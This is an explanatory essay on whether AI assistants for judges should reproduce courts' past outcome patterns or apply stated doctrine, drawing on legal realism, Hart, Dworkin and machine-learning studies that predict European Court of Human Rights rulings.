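# Should AI systems assisting judges mirror precedent or reason from principle?

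## What a legal assistant can be built to reproduce

An AI legal assistant for judges is software that reads the papers in a case and helps a judge decide it by finding the relevant law, summarising the file, drafting text or recommending a result. Judges and arbitrators already use off-the-shelf large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text), according to *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026). Surveys suggest that a majority of US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. The judge still makes the decision, but the assistant's makers must choose whether it should aim for the answer that courts would give, going by their record, or the answer that the stated law requires, although the two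 are usually the same.

A road accident shows how they can differ. Two friends who live in Nebraska crash while driving in Kansas, and the passenger, badly hurt, sues the driver. The driver has since moved to Wyoming, so a court there hears the case. The court values her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of that, while Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. Wyoming courts choose between the laws of two states by a fixed rule, *lex loci delicti*, under which the law of the place where the accident happened governs. An assistant that applies the rule recommends applying Kansas law and awarding $250,000.

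An assistant built on the record of what judges do might well recommend full compensation even where the law seems to require a cap on damages. In an experiment reported in Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (2021), 61 US federal judges each received one of eight versions of a case about an injured passenger, and many chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. When the court sat in Wyoming, the crash happened in Kansas and the passenger was the more sympathetic party, only about a third of the judges applied Kansas law, which had the cap, according to figures in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026). One explanation is that judges who had just read a gruesome account of the injuries thought it unjust to cut the award by two thirds, although that is not relevant under Wyoming's rule for choosing which state's law applies.

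The evidence for this one version is thin, because each version went to only seven or eight judges on average. When the driver was the sympathetic one, every judge applied the cap. Across all eight versions, though, the judges leaned against the cap. 31 percent applied it, about nine fewer judges than the 46 percent required by the law as the experimenters read it. An assistant trained on a long record with that leaning would tend towards Nebraska law and $750,000.

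A practice-matching assistant gives the answer courts would give. Its makers usually build it through outcome prediction, training a model on past cases labeled with the courts' decisions so that it can predict how a court would decide a new one. They can do this for a whole court or for a single judge. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes specialist models trained on the collected rulings of identified judges, alongside a general model trained on similar cases from many judges. A doctrine-applying assistant gives the answer that the stated law requires, regardless of how courts have tended to rule, so its makers have to supply that law and a way to apply it. Posner and Saran describe the same choice in older terms when they ask whether developers should train AI systems to obey the "law in action" or "formal law".

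### Doctrine and precedent

Doctrine means the rules, standards and tests that statutes and authoritative judgments set out for deciding a kind of case. Wyoming's doctrine is a rule in the strict sense, because the location of the crash determines the result. South Dakota, the other state in the experiment, uses a standard, which requires the judge to weigh the circumstances. Its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the accident and the parties. To identify that state, a judge considers where the injury and the careless conduct occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred.

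Such considerations are factors, meaning features of a case that count for one side without settling it. An unexplained injury to a prisoner is a factor in favour of a complaint of ill-treatment. In a South Dakota version of the accident case, one judge added up the factors pointing to Kansas, including the car rental and the passenger's long treatment there, and found the shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. Klerman and Spamann counted answers like that as departures from the law. Posner and Saran are not sure they were, since the standard lets a court look past the shared home for various reasons. So under a standard, though not under Wyoming's rule, the two assistants may disagree without either being plainly wrong about the law.

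A precedent is an earlier judgment that a later court must follow (binding) or may give weight to (persuasive). The judges in the South Dakota versions had both kinds in their case materials. In *Chambers v. Dakotah Charter*, the South Dakota Supreme Court applied its own state's law to a local passenger who fell from the steps of a local company's bus in Missouri. In *Selle v. Pierce*, it applied Nebraska law to a dispute between two Nebraskans over a defamatory letter that one of them had mailed to South Dakota. Both rulings bind a court applying South Dakota's choice-of-law doctrine. The opposing side cited *Peters*, a Hawaii decision that such a court may find instructive but is free to reject.

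Only part of a judgment binds later courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates the *ratio decidendi*, the ruling on the disputed point of law, from *obiter dicta*, other remarks that no later court has to follow. A court that meets a binding ratio must either follow it or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a narrower ruling and leaves the earlier result standing. The party resisting *Chambers* and *Selle* tried to distinguish them by arguing that the events in those cases touched several states, while everything in the present case happened in one. Only a court with the power to overrule may deprive the earlier decision of its force. Without that power, courts in common law countries such as England and the United States must follow or distinguish a precedent even if they think it wrong. In France,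 by contrast, the official view is that judgments only apply the law and never make it, though French lawyers cite them constantly.

An assistant could "mirror precedent" by following precedents as authority, which is part of applying doctrine, or by copying the statistical pattern of past outcomes. A precedent has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls practical authority, meaning that it partly makes the law what it is, so a single judgment from the right court can immediately change the correct answer. In a model fitted to thousands of outcomes, that judgment is just one more data point, and the resulting pattern has no ratio that a lawyer could distinguish. Most of the cases in such a record are not precedents at all, because they turned on their facts and raised no dispute about the law.

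At most, the pattern has theoretical authority, the Encyclopedia's term for a decision that gives good reason to believe something about the law without helping to constitute it. If experienced judges keep avoiding the cap, they may have noticed something in the law that a plain reading misses, or they may be bending the law, and a judge cannot tell which from the pattern alone.

### Formalism, realism and the word "principle"

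The two designs roughly match two old views of judging. One is legal formalism, the view that judges do, or should, decide cases by applying legal rules and precedents to the facts. *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism* (Leiter, 2010) divides this view into two claims. The first is that the law is determinate, meaning that the legitimate legal reasons justify only one outcome, in all cases or at least in a significant range of them. The second is that adjudication is autonomous, meaning that the judge can reach that outcome without turning to morality or political philosophy. Leiter distinguishes this from "Vulgar Formalism", the view that judging is nothing but mechanical deduction, which he says nobody today cares to hold. A doctrine-applying assistant does not depend on the vulgar version, but it does need enough determinacy for the stated law to yield an answer.

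Legal realism is the view that judges respond largely to the facts and to considerations outside the stated rules. Leiter's *Toward a Naturalized Jurisprudence* (1997) finds that everyone commonly counted among the American Realists endorsed one descriptive claim, that judges "respond primarily to the stimulus of the facts". Whether judges ought to do so is a separate dispute.

If the realists are right, the written reasons in a judgment may be a poor guide to why the judge ruled that way. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave federal judges a war crimes appeal and varied legally irrelevant details about the defendant. The rates of upholding the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's characteristics and focused on precedent and policy. An assistant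 meant to match judges' practice therefore has to learn from outcomes. One trained only to imitate the written reasons would learn what Posner calls the "official story" of law and miss the weight judges give to different factors, which isn't set out in any rule.

"Principle" is the other ambiguous word, and in the Wyoming case its meanings can lead to different results. Here it mainly means doctrine as written. Reasoning from the stated rule leads to Kansas law and its cap. But a lawyer may also use "principle" to mean the purpose of a statute. Defenders of damage caps argue that juries tend to overcompensate when a harm is hard to value. If that is why Kansas had a cap, someone reasoning from purpose would ask whether the cap should apply to an amount set by a judge.

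The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the word in another way, for the principles that best fit and justify past decisions taken together, including moral principles. An adviser working this way might start from the idea that people who carelessly injure others should compensate them for the whole loss, and might add that fourteen US state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages of this kind. (The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, after the judges in the experiment had given their answers.) Like practice-matching, Dworkin's method starts from past decisions, but it looks for principles that would justify them, and those may not be the best predictors of the next decision.

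### What the assistant does for the judge

Research and summary come first in the judge's day, and they least raise the question of whether to mirror precedent or reason from principle. Posner and Saran review studies in which language models retrieved relevant precedents from a database, and one in which GPT-4's summaries of US Supreme Court opinions rivalled those of human experts. A judge may also ask a model a single narrow question. One US appellate judge asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. For work like this, the two assistants should give the Wyoming judge much the same material: the rule, the Kansas statute, and the findings about the injuries. A model tuned to outcomes might still put the injuries near the top of its summary.

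A recommendation has to name a winner and a draft judgment must also justify the choice, so the assistant's design directly affects what the judge reads. Drafting is especially awkward for the practice-matching assistant. It may correctly predict that judges will avoid the cap, but dislike of the cap is not a valid reason under Wyoming's rule, and most of the judges' opinions in the experiment did not mention how the cap would affect the passenger's recovery. The assistant would have to justify applying Nebraska law on some other ground. A doctrine-applying assistant can at least give the rule as its reason. Even then, as Posner warned in the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, it is unclear whether the reasons a language model gives are what produced its answer.

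Prediction can also be useful without recommending anything. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) proposed that a court with a long queue could use it to prioritize applications in which a violation seems very likely.

### The European Court of Human Rights

Much of the research on outcome prediction draws on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court rules on complaints, nearly all brought by individuals, that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty drafted in 1950 to protect civil and political rights. Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, Article 6 protects the right to a fair trial, and Article 8 covers private and family life, home and correspondence.

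Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights must first exhaust the effective remedies in their own country's courts, and then apply within four months of the last national decision. The Court checks such procedural conditions at the admissibility stage, and its leaflet for applicants, *Your application to the ECHR*, warns that the Court dismisses the great majority of applications without examining their merits. A single judge rejects the clearly inadmissible ones, and nobody can appeal against that decision. Repetitive cases, on issues where the Court has already ruled several times, go to a Committee of three judges, and the rest go to a Chamber of seven. For 2015, Aletras and colleagues report 891 judgments on the merits and some 83,700 applications that the Court declared inadmissible or struck out. The Court did not publish those rejections, so a model trained on its judgments learns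 only from the small fraction of cases that got through.

A Grand Chamber of 17 judges sits above the Chambers. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judicial formations & Administrative entities* calls its involvement "the exception to the rule". Within three months of a Chamber's judgment, either party may ask for the case to be referred to the Grand Chamber, and a panel of five judges decides whether to accept. A Chamber can also relinquish a case to the Grand Chamber before giving judgment. The Court's *Rules of Court* (2025) allow this when the case raises a serious question of interpretation, and require it when the result might be inconsistent with the Court's case-law. If the Court finds a violation, it can award compensation, but it cannot set aside the national court's decision. The Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe monitors whether the state complies.

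The judgments follow a standard layout, which makes them convenient for text analysis:

- "Procedure" records the steps before the Court, from the application to the judgment.
- "The facts" contains the circumstances of the case (what happened to the applicant, and usually what the national courts did about it) and the relevant law, mostly domestic provisions.
- "The law" takes up the alleged violations, giving the parties' submissions and then the Court's own reasoning on the merits.
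- "Operative provisions" announces whether there was a violation of each article at issue. Prediction studies take their labels from this finding.

Judges may attach separate opinions to a judgment. The Court itself writes the account of a case's circumstances, so the account that prediction studies use as "the facts" already reflects the Court's choices about what mattered.

The European Court of Human Rights has no legal obligation to follow its past judgments, as Khyzhniak (2025) explains in *Previous judgments as narrative constraint*, but when it openly departs from one it has to explain why. Its past judgments are therefore not quite "binding" and not quite "persuasive". The Court holds that legal certainty, foreseeability and equality before the law require it not to depart from its precedents "without good reason". It found such a reason in *Vilho Eskelinen and Others v. Finland*.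 Under an earlier judgment, *Pellegrin v. France*, whether Article 6 applied to a dispute between a civil servant and the state depended on the nature of the applicant's functions. The Court reviewed the cases decided since, concluded that this test "has not simplified the analysis", and replaced it.

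## The legal realist argument and its critics

The argument for a practice-matching assistant comes from the American legal realists, a loose group of lawyers and scholars who wrote mostly in the 1920s and 1930s, and from Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge whose work they built on. None of them had a machine in mind. Pieced together from their writings and applied to one, the argument has four steps:

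1. In the cases that reach a judge, the stated rules often leave more than one result open.
2. Experienced judges respond to the facts of those cases in regular patterns.
3. The patterns contain practical knowledge, and people who know them can predict what courts will do.
4. An assistant that advises judges should therefore learn the patterns and recommend what they suggest.

The claims about open rules and regular patterns describe judges, and evidence can support or undermine those claims, but the conclusion is about what an adviser ought to say. Someone could accept everything the realists say about judges and still want the assistant to recommend the Kansas cap.

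### Holmes and the client's question

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes observed that people pay lawyers to predict when courts will use the power of the state against them. He advised anyone who wants to see the law clearly to look at it as a "bad man" would, someone who has no interest in right and wrong but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. This man doesn't care about axioms or deductions, only about what the Massachusetts courts are likely to do. Holmes largely agreed with him, and defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact." On this view, a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that you will pay damages if you break it.

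This is good advice for clients, who can be badly served by a lawyer who reads only the rule. Suppose the driver's insurer offers the Wyoming passenger $300,000 for her pain and disfigurement. Under the rule she would get $250,000 at trial, so she should accept. But if only a third of judges would apply the cap, as in the experiment, her award at trial would average about $583,000, and she should probably refuse.

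Holmes also explained why the rule might mislead. "You can give any conclusion a logical form," he wrote. A judge can always find an implied condition in a contract, and does so because of some belief about policy or the practice of the community. In his example of injured workers, judges told juries that an employer was liable only for negligence, yet juries generally found for the worker whenever a case reached them. Holmes thought the old policy of the law no longer matched the view of much of the public, which wanted some businesses to insure the safety of the people they dealt with. An AI system trained on those verdicts would have picked up the public's view, which a system applying the judges' instruction would have missed.

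But Holmes did not want judges to copy the past. He found it "revolting" to have no better reason for a rule than that someone laid it down in the time of Henry IV, and worse if the reasons for the rule had since disappeared and it survived through "blind imitation of the past". He recommended prediction to people who deal with courts, but he thought judges had a duty to weigh social advantage and complained that they had failed in it. An AI assistant that followed his view would give the passenger's lawyer a forecast, but would explain to the judge what the cap is for, whether it achieves that, and what is given up for it.

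### Open rules and regular patterns

*Toward a Naturalized Jurisprudence*, by the philosopher Brian Leiter, is the best-known modern restatement of the realists' view. Leiter argues that the realists thought lawyers' own methods left the law open to more than one reading. Courts accept both strict and loose ways of reading a precedent, as well as conflicting canons of statutory interpretation, so an honest lawyer can draw at least two rules from the same text. Karl Llewellyn, a specialist in commercial law and a leading realist, thought this was true "in any case doubtful enough to make litigation respectable".

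That claim is narrower than the one people often attribute to the realists. They were talking about cases that people bother to litigate, especially those that go to appeal, and few people pay to fight over a question with an obvious answer. The claim suits South Dakota's "most significant relationship" standard, because the judges' pattern of leaning away from the cap fills a gap in the law there, which is a reason to follow it. It does not suit Wyoming, where the rule is fixed and nobody disputed where the car crashed. Judges leaned away from the cap there too, but that pattern competes with the law, so an argument based on gaps in the law does not support following it.

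The realists' best evidence for regular patterns came from commercial disputes. Herman Oliphant studied a line of cases on promises not to compete in which the courts seemed to contradict one another. He found that they had enforced every promise made by someone selling a business and none made by an employee. Llewellyn studied a New York rule under which a buyer who rejected goods and stated his objections lost the right to raise any others. He found that in each case where the courts applied the rule with surprising harshness, the market price had fallen and the buyer was looking for a way out of the deal. The judges were using a rule about stating objections to hold merchants to their bargains.

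Underhill Moore tried to predict how courts would rule on banks' conduct from a single variable. He wanted to establish how banks in a locality normally behaved, measure how far a particular bank had departed from that, and find the point at which a court would rule against it.

According to Max Radin, different judges respond alike because they recognise standard transactions from their experience as citizens and lawyers, and already have a sense of what is fair in them. Leiter concedes that the realists did little more than hint at an explanation. They inferred a shared background from patterns in judges' responses, which might have had other causes.

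Jerome Frank, the most radical of the group, thought the decisive causes were personal. In the conventional formula, a rule applied to facts produces a decision. In Frank's, the stimuli affecting the judge combine with the judge's personality to produce it. Nobody can trace all the peculiarities of a judge's life, so the result isn't reliably predictable. Frank was an outlier, according to Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports (2022), though many later writers took his view for the realist position. Most realists thought that appellate decisions followed "situation-types", such as the employee's promise or the falling market.

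If Llewellyn was right, an AI model of a whole court could learn something its judges share, but if Frank was right, it would average over their individual quirks. A model of one judge might still predict that judge well since, as Leiter notes, it is possible to predict decisions without knowing their causes. But it would be strange for an assistant to advise a judge to follow her own quirks, let alone another judge's.

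For a long time, empirical studies of how regular the patterns are gave disappointing results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* describes the best social-scientific accounts of judging as better than coin tosses, "but not much". Researchers who applied machine learning to the Strasbourg court's cases reported better results and took them as support for realism, but that claim depends heavily on what text they gave their models.

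### Practical knowledge and predictability

Commercial law is also where the patterns look most like knowledge. A judge who knows a trade can tell an ordinary delay from an attempt to take unfair advantage, and merchants expect rulings that reflect the difference. Llewellyn wrote this expectation into Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales. The code requires good faith, including observance of "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing in the trade". On his account, judges would apply such standards even without the provision. Oliphant likewise wanted rules specific enough to describe how courts actually decided cases, and called this a "return" to following precedent.

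This weakens the case for a practice-matching assistant. Once someone understands a pattern and approves of it, a legislature or a higher court can state it as a rule, and a doctrine-applying assistant can then apply it. Only a practice-matching assistant can reproduce patterns that nobody has managed to put into words, but those are also the hardest to check for good sense.

Some patterns in past decisions clearly give judges no reason to follow them. *Law and Behavior* (2014) describes the core idea of political scientists' "attitudinal model" as the claim that ideology matters more than law in explaining what judges do. If a court's record fits that model, an assistant that learned the pattern would pass on past judges' politics as advice. Llewellyn distinguished the situation-type from "fireside equities", the pull of sympathy for the particular people in court, and thought the situation-type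 usually mattered more. In the Wyoming experiment, though, sympathy seems to have mattered a great deal.

A model trained to predict case outcomes learns the effects of judges' sympathies, politics and knowledge of the trade alike, because all three improve its predictions. To keep one and discard the others, its makers need a standard that does not come from those outcomes.

Predictability is a separate argument, and it would hold even if the patterns contained no wisdom. People plan around what courts do, but only as far as they can find it out. Merchants know the customs of their trade. A driver deciding how much insurance to buy can look up a cap on damages but cannot see a tendency spread over thousands of judgments. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, expect that richer litigants would use prediction tools to gain an advantage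 over poorer ones. A court could reduce that advantage by publishing its assistant's forecasts, but people would still have to consult a machine to learn what a statute might have told them.

### From what judges do to what an assistant should advise

Suppose the patterns are real and at least some of them are sensible. Leiter's next step borrows from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that evidence never singles out one scientific theory. Quine concluded that philosophers should stop trying to prove theories from the ground up and study how people actually arrive at them. Leiter argues similarly that because legal reasons often fail to single out one decision, scholars should stop theorizing about how judges ought to justify their decisions and study which facts and reasons cause which rulings.

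Critics reply that the law can leave two results open and still rule out a third, and that a theory which identifies the permissible results is worth having. Leiter's side answers that this gives a judge little guidance in choosing between the two. That is fair, but the descriptive study gives her no more guidance, since it shows only that most of her colleagues choose the first. Leiter's proposal may well be more fruitful as a research programme for scholars, but for someone advising a judge, a list of the permissible results and the grounds for each seems more useful than a count of how other judges chose.

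Leiter calls the view that there is little point in telling judges how to decide "quietism." Ursin (2012), in *Clarifying the Normative Dimension of Legal Realism*, describes two versions. In the strong one, judges cannot help responding to the facts, so advising them makes no sense. That would make every AI assistant for judges pointless, even one that recommended what they would have decided anyway. The argument also rests on a fact about human psychology that need not hold for software, because its makers can choose what it recommends.

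The milder version, which Leiter links to Llewellyn, holds that judges ought to do what they largely do already. This supports an assistant that matches existing practice, but only where someone has examined the practice and found it good. Llewellyn judged each field separately, and he approved of how courts handled commercial disputes. But Ursin shows that in accident law, Llewellyn and Leon Green pressed courts to abandon rules that protected even negligent defendants. Llewellyn described courts that refused to hold food sellers strictly liable as "hampered in their vision". An assistant that followed his views would have matched practice in a dispute over a rejected shipment but argued against it in a case about contaminated food.

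Other readers of the realists reach a similar conclusion. Dagan (2024) argues in *The Real Legacy of American Legal Realism* that Leiter is wrong to reduce realism to a descriptive theory. *What is a realist theory of law?* argues that realists do not assume an accurate description of the law will show it to be morally defensible.

One can be a realist about judges and still be a formalist about advice. The political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, leading proponents of the attitudinal model, deny that judges decide by following legal rules. Yet they accept this as an ideal. Regier's *Two Views of the Legal Cathedral* quotes them: "That is indeed how judges should decide their cases—if only they could". Anyone who agrees has a reason to build an assistant that applies doctrine, since it might help judges follow legal rules, which they find hard to do alone.

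### Hart's reply

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked the idea that law is a prediction of what courts will do by looking at it from the judge's point of view. If the idea is right, a judge who wants to know what the law is before she decides a case has to predict her own decision. She could make either prediction come true by deciding that way.

In *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argues that a judge who punishes someone takes the rule as a guide and the breach of it as the reason for punishing. A spectator may treat the rule as a forecast of what judges will do, but for the judge its predictive side is "irrelevant to his purposes". Hart uses two English habits to distinguish a rule from regular behaviour, which alone gives nobody a reason to join in. Many people went to the cinema every week, and men took their hats off in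 church. Only the second was a rule, because people said that a man *must* do it and criticised him if he did not.

Hart's two objections apply to different versions of the prediction theory. Green (2011), in *Leiter on the Legal Realists*, distinguishes a theory that reduces law to particular judgments from one that reduces it to regularities in how officials in a jurisdiction behave. The puzzle about predicting oneself is a problem for the first theory. It does little to weaken the second, since a judge can study how other judges in her state have behaved without forecasting her own decision. Hart's cinema example is the stronger objection to the second theory. A judge who learns that most judges would avoid the cap here has learned about a habit, and she still has to ask whether they were right.

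Leiter replies that Hart misread the realists. Hart thought they were defining the word "law", when they were trying to explain what courts do and help lawyers predict it. This is a persuasive defence of the realists, and it means that Hart's criticism does not undermine their claims about judges. But it does not help the practice-matching assistant much, because the assistant would be advising a judge, who cannot decide a legal question by predicting how judges will rule. Predictions about other people can still be useful to her. A trial judge may want to know whether an appeal court would reverse her. If her colleagues usually rule differently, she might also check whether she has misread the rule. In both cases, she still needs a legal ground for her order.

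Hart's argument also has a gap. According to *Formalism, Realism, and the Concept of Law*, a theory that bases law on social behaviour can show only that judges act as if they had a duty to apply the rules. Showing that they actually have this duty requires a further argument about what judges owe to other people.

### Why a judge should follow the stated law

That further argument does not require the orthodoxy the realists attacked, which *Legal Realism and Legal Reality* (Etchemendy, 2021) describes as the belief that judges never make law and that the law has no gaps. Few people defend this belief now, and it may never have been as common as the realists implied. *Rebuttal to Judge Posner* (Livermore, 2010) cites the historian Brian Tamanaha's finding that jurists of the supposedly formalist era held quite realistic views of judging. A modern formalist can accept that judges have leanings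 and still argue that an adviser should not reinforce them.

One reason is the authority of the legislature. The Kansas cap came from elected lawmakers, whose job was to weigh injured people's losses against the cost of insurance. Judges who avoid the cap because they find it harsh replace that decision with their own view. Holmes himself made this point forcefully in 1905, when he dissented from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Lochner v. New York* to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours. He wrote that a majority was entitled to turn its opinions into law, whether or not he agreed with the economics behind them.

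The argument is weaker where no legislature has passed a law. Judges developed much of the law of contract and accidents themselves, so they override nobody's vote when they revise it.

Both sides can appeal to equal treatment. A practice-matching assistant would treat the next passenger as courts have treated passengers before her, which is a kind of equality. If most of them escaped the cap, applying it to her would seem unequal. Formalists answer that people are alike for legal purposes when they are alike in the respects the law makes relevant. Two passengers hurt in the same way on the same Kansas road should recover the same amount, however likeable they are. A model that had learned from judges like those in the experiment would recommend different amounts. The formalist answer is stronger where the law specifies which respects matter, as Wyoming's does. Under an open standard, the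 parties can reasonably disagree about which ones matter.

The formalist's remaining argument is that a judge has to explain an important decision publicly, and the losing party can attack the explanation on appeal. Pasquale and Cashwell stress that people can question judges and their clerks and rebuke them for discrimination, while the people affected by many predictive systems cannot understand the result. A Wisconsin official defending sentencing algorithms gave a realist's reply, that a judge's head is a black box too. That may be true, but a written reason is useful even if it did not cause the decision, because a higher court can test it and the next litigant can hold the court to it.

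None of this settles how a judge should decide when it is unclear whether a rule applies. In a later chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, because its makers had never weighed the peace of the park against the child's fun. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture". He thought it a vice to hide the need to choose by fixing the word's meaning in advance, which settles future cases "in the dark".

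Open texture does not leave judges free to do as they like. Hart contrasted courts with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains, he accepted that judges have some discretion but denied that it turns judging into that game. In a 1956 essay, which Shaw analyses in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart described discretion as reasoned and constrained, between applying a fixed rule and choosing arbitrarily. An assistant built on Hart's view would apply the rule to the car, but for the toy it would tell the judge that the rule does not settle the matter and set out the interests at stake.

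### Dworkin and the training of language models

Ronald Dworkin did not think judges had to choose between following past decisions and reasoning from principle. In his view, the principles that best fit and justify those decisions are part of the law. He therefore disputed the realists' starting point, holding that there is usually a right answer even in cases where they thought the rules gave none.

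Dworkin's book *Law's Empire* (1986) discusses the English case *McLoughlin v. O'Brian*. A mother was at home when a road accident injured her family, and she suffered severe shock when she saw them in hospital. Earlier courts had compensated people who suffered such shock at the scene or soon after reaching it. A model fitted to those outcomes might well have learned that claimants have to be at the scene. Dworkin thought that requirement was arbitrary unless some principle could explain why the place should matter. Other principles also fitted the earlier cases. One would compensate any emotional injury that a careless driver could reasonably foresee, and another would add a limit to prevent ruinous liability. To choose between them, the judge has to ask which is morally better.

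The same method separates a pattern from the principle that might underlie it. The principle of full compensation for careless injury does not explain why judges in the Wyoming experiment applied the cap whenever they sympathised with the driver. A Dworkinian assistant that relied on this principle would therefore treat those rulings as mistakes. It would also have to account for the Wyoming precedents that adopted a fixed rule.

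Able judges disagree about which justification is best, and an AI assistant that picked one would be relying on moral views it got from its training. It can rely less on those views by setting out the rival principles, showing which decisions each one fits, and letting the judge choose.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, sees a similar structure in how developers train language models. A model first learns from a large body of text to predict likely continuations of a prompt, much as a judge extends a line of precedents to a new case. Sometimes several continuations are plausible, or the most likely one is harmful, such as a recipe for anthrax. Developers therefore also train the model to follow principles like helpfulness and fairness, as a judge turns to justice or policy when the precedents support more than one rule. Caputo pairs Dworkin's theory with Constitutional AI,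 which trains a model using a written set of principles. He pairs law professor Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning by analogy with methods that guide a model with example cases.

The comparison helps show that one assistant could both learn from past decisions and be held to principles. It is less convincing where Caputo likens precedent to training data. A passage in the training data has none of the authority of a binding precedent, and developers can train a model not to follow it. Developers can also choose the principles, whereas Dworkin's judge has to find principles that justify the decisions of her own legal system. A list written for a general-purpose chatbot would therefore be inadequate for an assistant advising a court in Wyoming.

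## Predicting the European Court of Human Rights from past cases

If judges respond to facts in regular ways, as the legal realists claimed, a program trained on enough past cases should be able to predict a court's rulings from the facts. Researchers have tried this repeatedly with the European Court of Human Rights since 2016. Their models are the simplest working examples of an assistant that matches judges' past practice.

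### From judgment to score

The builders first collect judgments and decide which parts of each one the model may use. They turn that text into features, which are numbers a program can process, such as how often the phrase "police custody" occurs. They label each case "violation" or "no violation" of a particular article, following the Court's finding even where some of its judges dissented. They then train a classifier to find the weights, one per feature, that best separate the two groups, without ever giving it an interpretation of the Convention. To test the model, they run it on cases they held back from training and count how often its predictions match the Court's findings.

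A toy model for complaints of ill-treatment in custody shows what the weights do. Suppose that training has produced these numbers:

- documented injury in custody: +1.5
- no explanation by the state: +1.0
- the respondent is state X: +0.8
- constant: −1.5

The model adds the constant to the weights of the features that are present. It converts the total, *z*, into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives 0.5 when the total is zero and approaches 1 as the total rises and 0 as it falls.

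| Features present | Total | Predicted chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| No explanation | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Injury | 0 | 0.50 |
| Injury, state X | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Injury, no explanation | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Injury, no explanation, state X | 1.8 | 0.86 |

For a prisoner with a documented injury that the government has tried to explain, the model puts the chance of a violation at 0.50, or at 0.69 if the government is that of state X. Under the doctrine, the outcome depends on whether the injury happened in custody and whether the explanation is convincing, not on which state is defending the case.

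The weight for state X could arise without any prejudice among the judges. The state may have worse prisons, or its courts may reject more good complaints, which then go to Strasbourg. Either would make violations by state X more common in the record. Someone predicting the result would be right to take that into account, but a judge who did so would be holding other people's cases against the government.

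The toy model also makes errors because it adds each feature's weight separately. A missing explanation matters only when there is an injury to explain, but the model adds 1.0 for it even when no injury is documented, which raises such a complaint from 0.18 to 0.38. A more flexible model can learn that the two features matter jointly if its training cases include enough of each combination, whereas a lawyer can learn this by reading the rule.

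### The 2016 study

Aletras and colleagues published the first systematic study of this kind. They took English-language judgments on Articles 3, 6 and 8 from HUDOC, the Court's online database. To balance violations and non-violations, they kept every case in the smaller group and drew the same number at random from the larger one. That left 584 cases: 250 on Article 3, 80 on Article 6 and 254 on Article 8. Half were violations, so random guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time.

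The researchers used as features the 2,000 most frequent words and phrases, up to four words long, in each set of cases. They also grouped phrases that tended to occur in the same cases into 30 "topics" per article. Their classifier, a linear support vector machine, adds up weighted features like the toy model, but it chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the two groups, and it outputs the group a case falls into rather than a probability. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, and they did this ten times so that every case was tested once.

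Predictions were most accurate when they combined the topics with the "Circumstances" section, averaging 79 percent (75 percent for Article 3, 84 for Article 6 and 78 for Article 8). "Circumstances" alone averaged 76 percent. The "Law" section, which contains the legal arguments, averaged 62 percent, the lowest of any part of the judgment.

Aletras and colleagues argued that this gap lends "some support" to the realist idea that judges in hard cases respond mainly to the facts, if "Circumstances" is a crude stand-in for non-legal facts and "Law" for legal reasons.

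### Does the result support realism?

The comparison between the two sections is unreliable because 360 of the 584 cases had no "Law" section for the model to use (162 on Article 3, 52 on Article 6 and 146 on Article 8). Aletras and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that the Court found these cases inadmissible, so they count as non-violations. But the data contain only 292 non-violations, so at least 68 of the cases without the section must have been violations. They also write that every case had already passed the first admissibility stage.

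The 62 percent score is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. If all 292 non-violations had lacked the section, a model could have been right 88 percent of the time by answering "violation" whenever the section was there. The much lower score suggests that the section was missing from cases with both outcomes, perhaps because the software that divided up the judgments missed some headings. Suppose the missing sections were split evenly between the outcomes, and the model got half of those cases right by chance. To reach 62 percent overall, it would have had to get about 81 percent of the other 224 cases right, which is better than "Circumstances" did. This arithmetic is rough, but it means the study cannot show that facts predict the Court's decisions better than legal reasons do.

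A high score for the "Law" section would not have been evidence for formalism either, because that section sometimes includes the outcome. In *Palau-Martinez v. France*, for example, the Court writes that it "has found a violation" of two articles. A model given that sentence is only recognising a decision the Court has already announced.

The facts may reveal the outcome more subtly, because the Court writes them too. Aletras and colleagues used them only because they could not get the original applications and the parties' briefs. They admit that the Court might word the facts to fit the result it prefers, but give three reasons to think this does limited harm. The Court mostly relies on national courts for its account of events, it has to appear impartial, and the parties seldom dispute what happened, only whether it broke the law. Those are good reasons to believe that the facts are accurate,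 but the Court could still be selective about which facts it includes.

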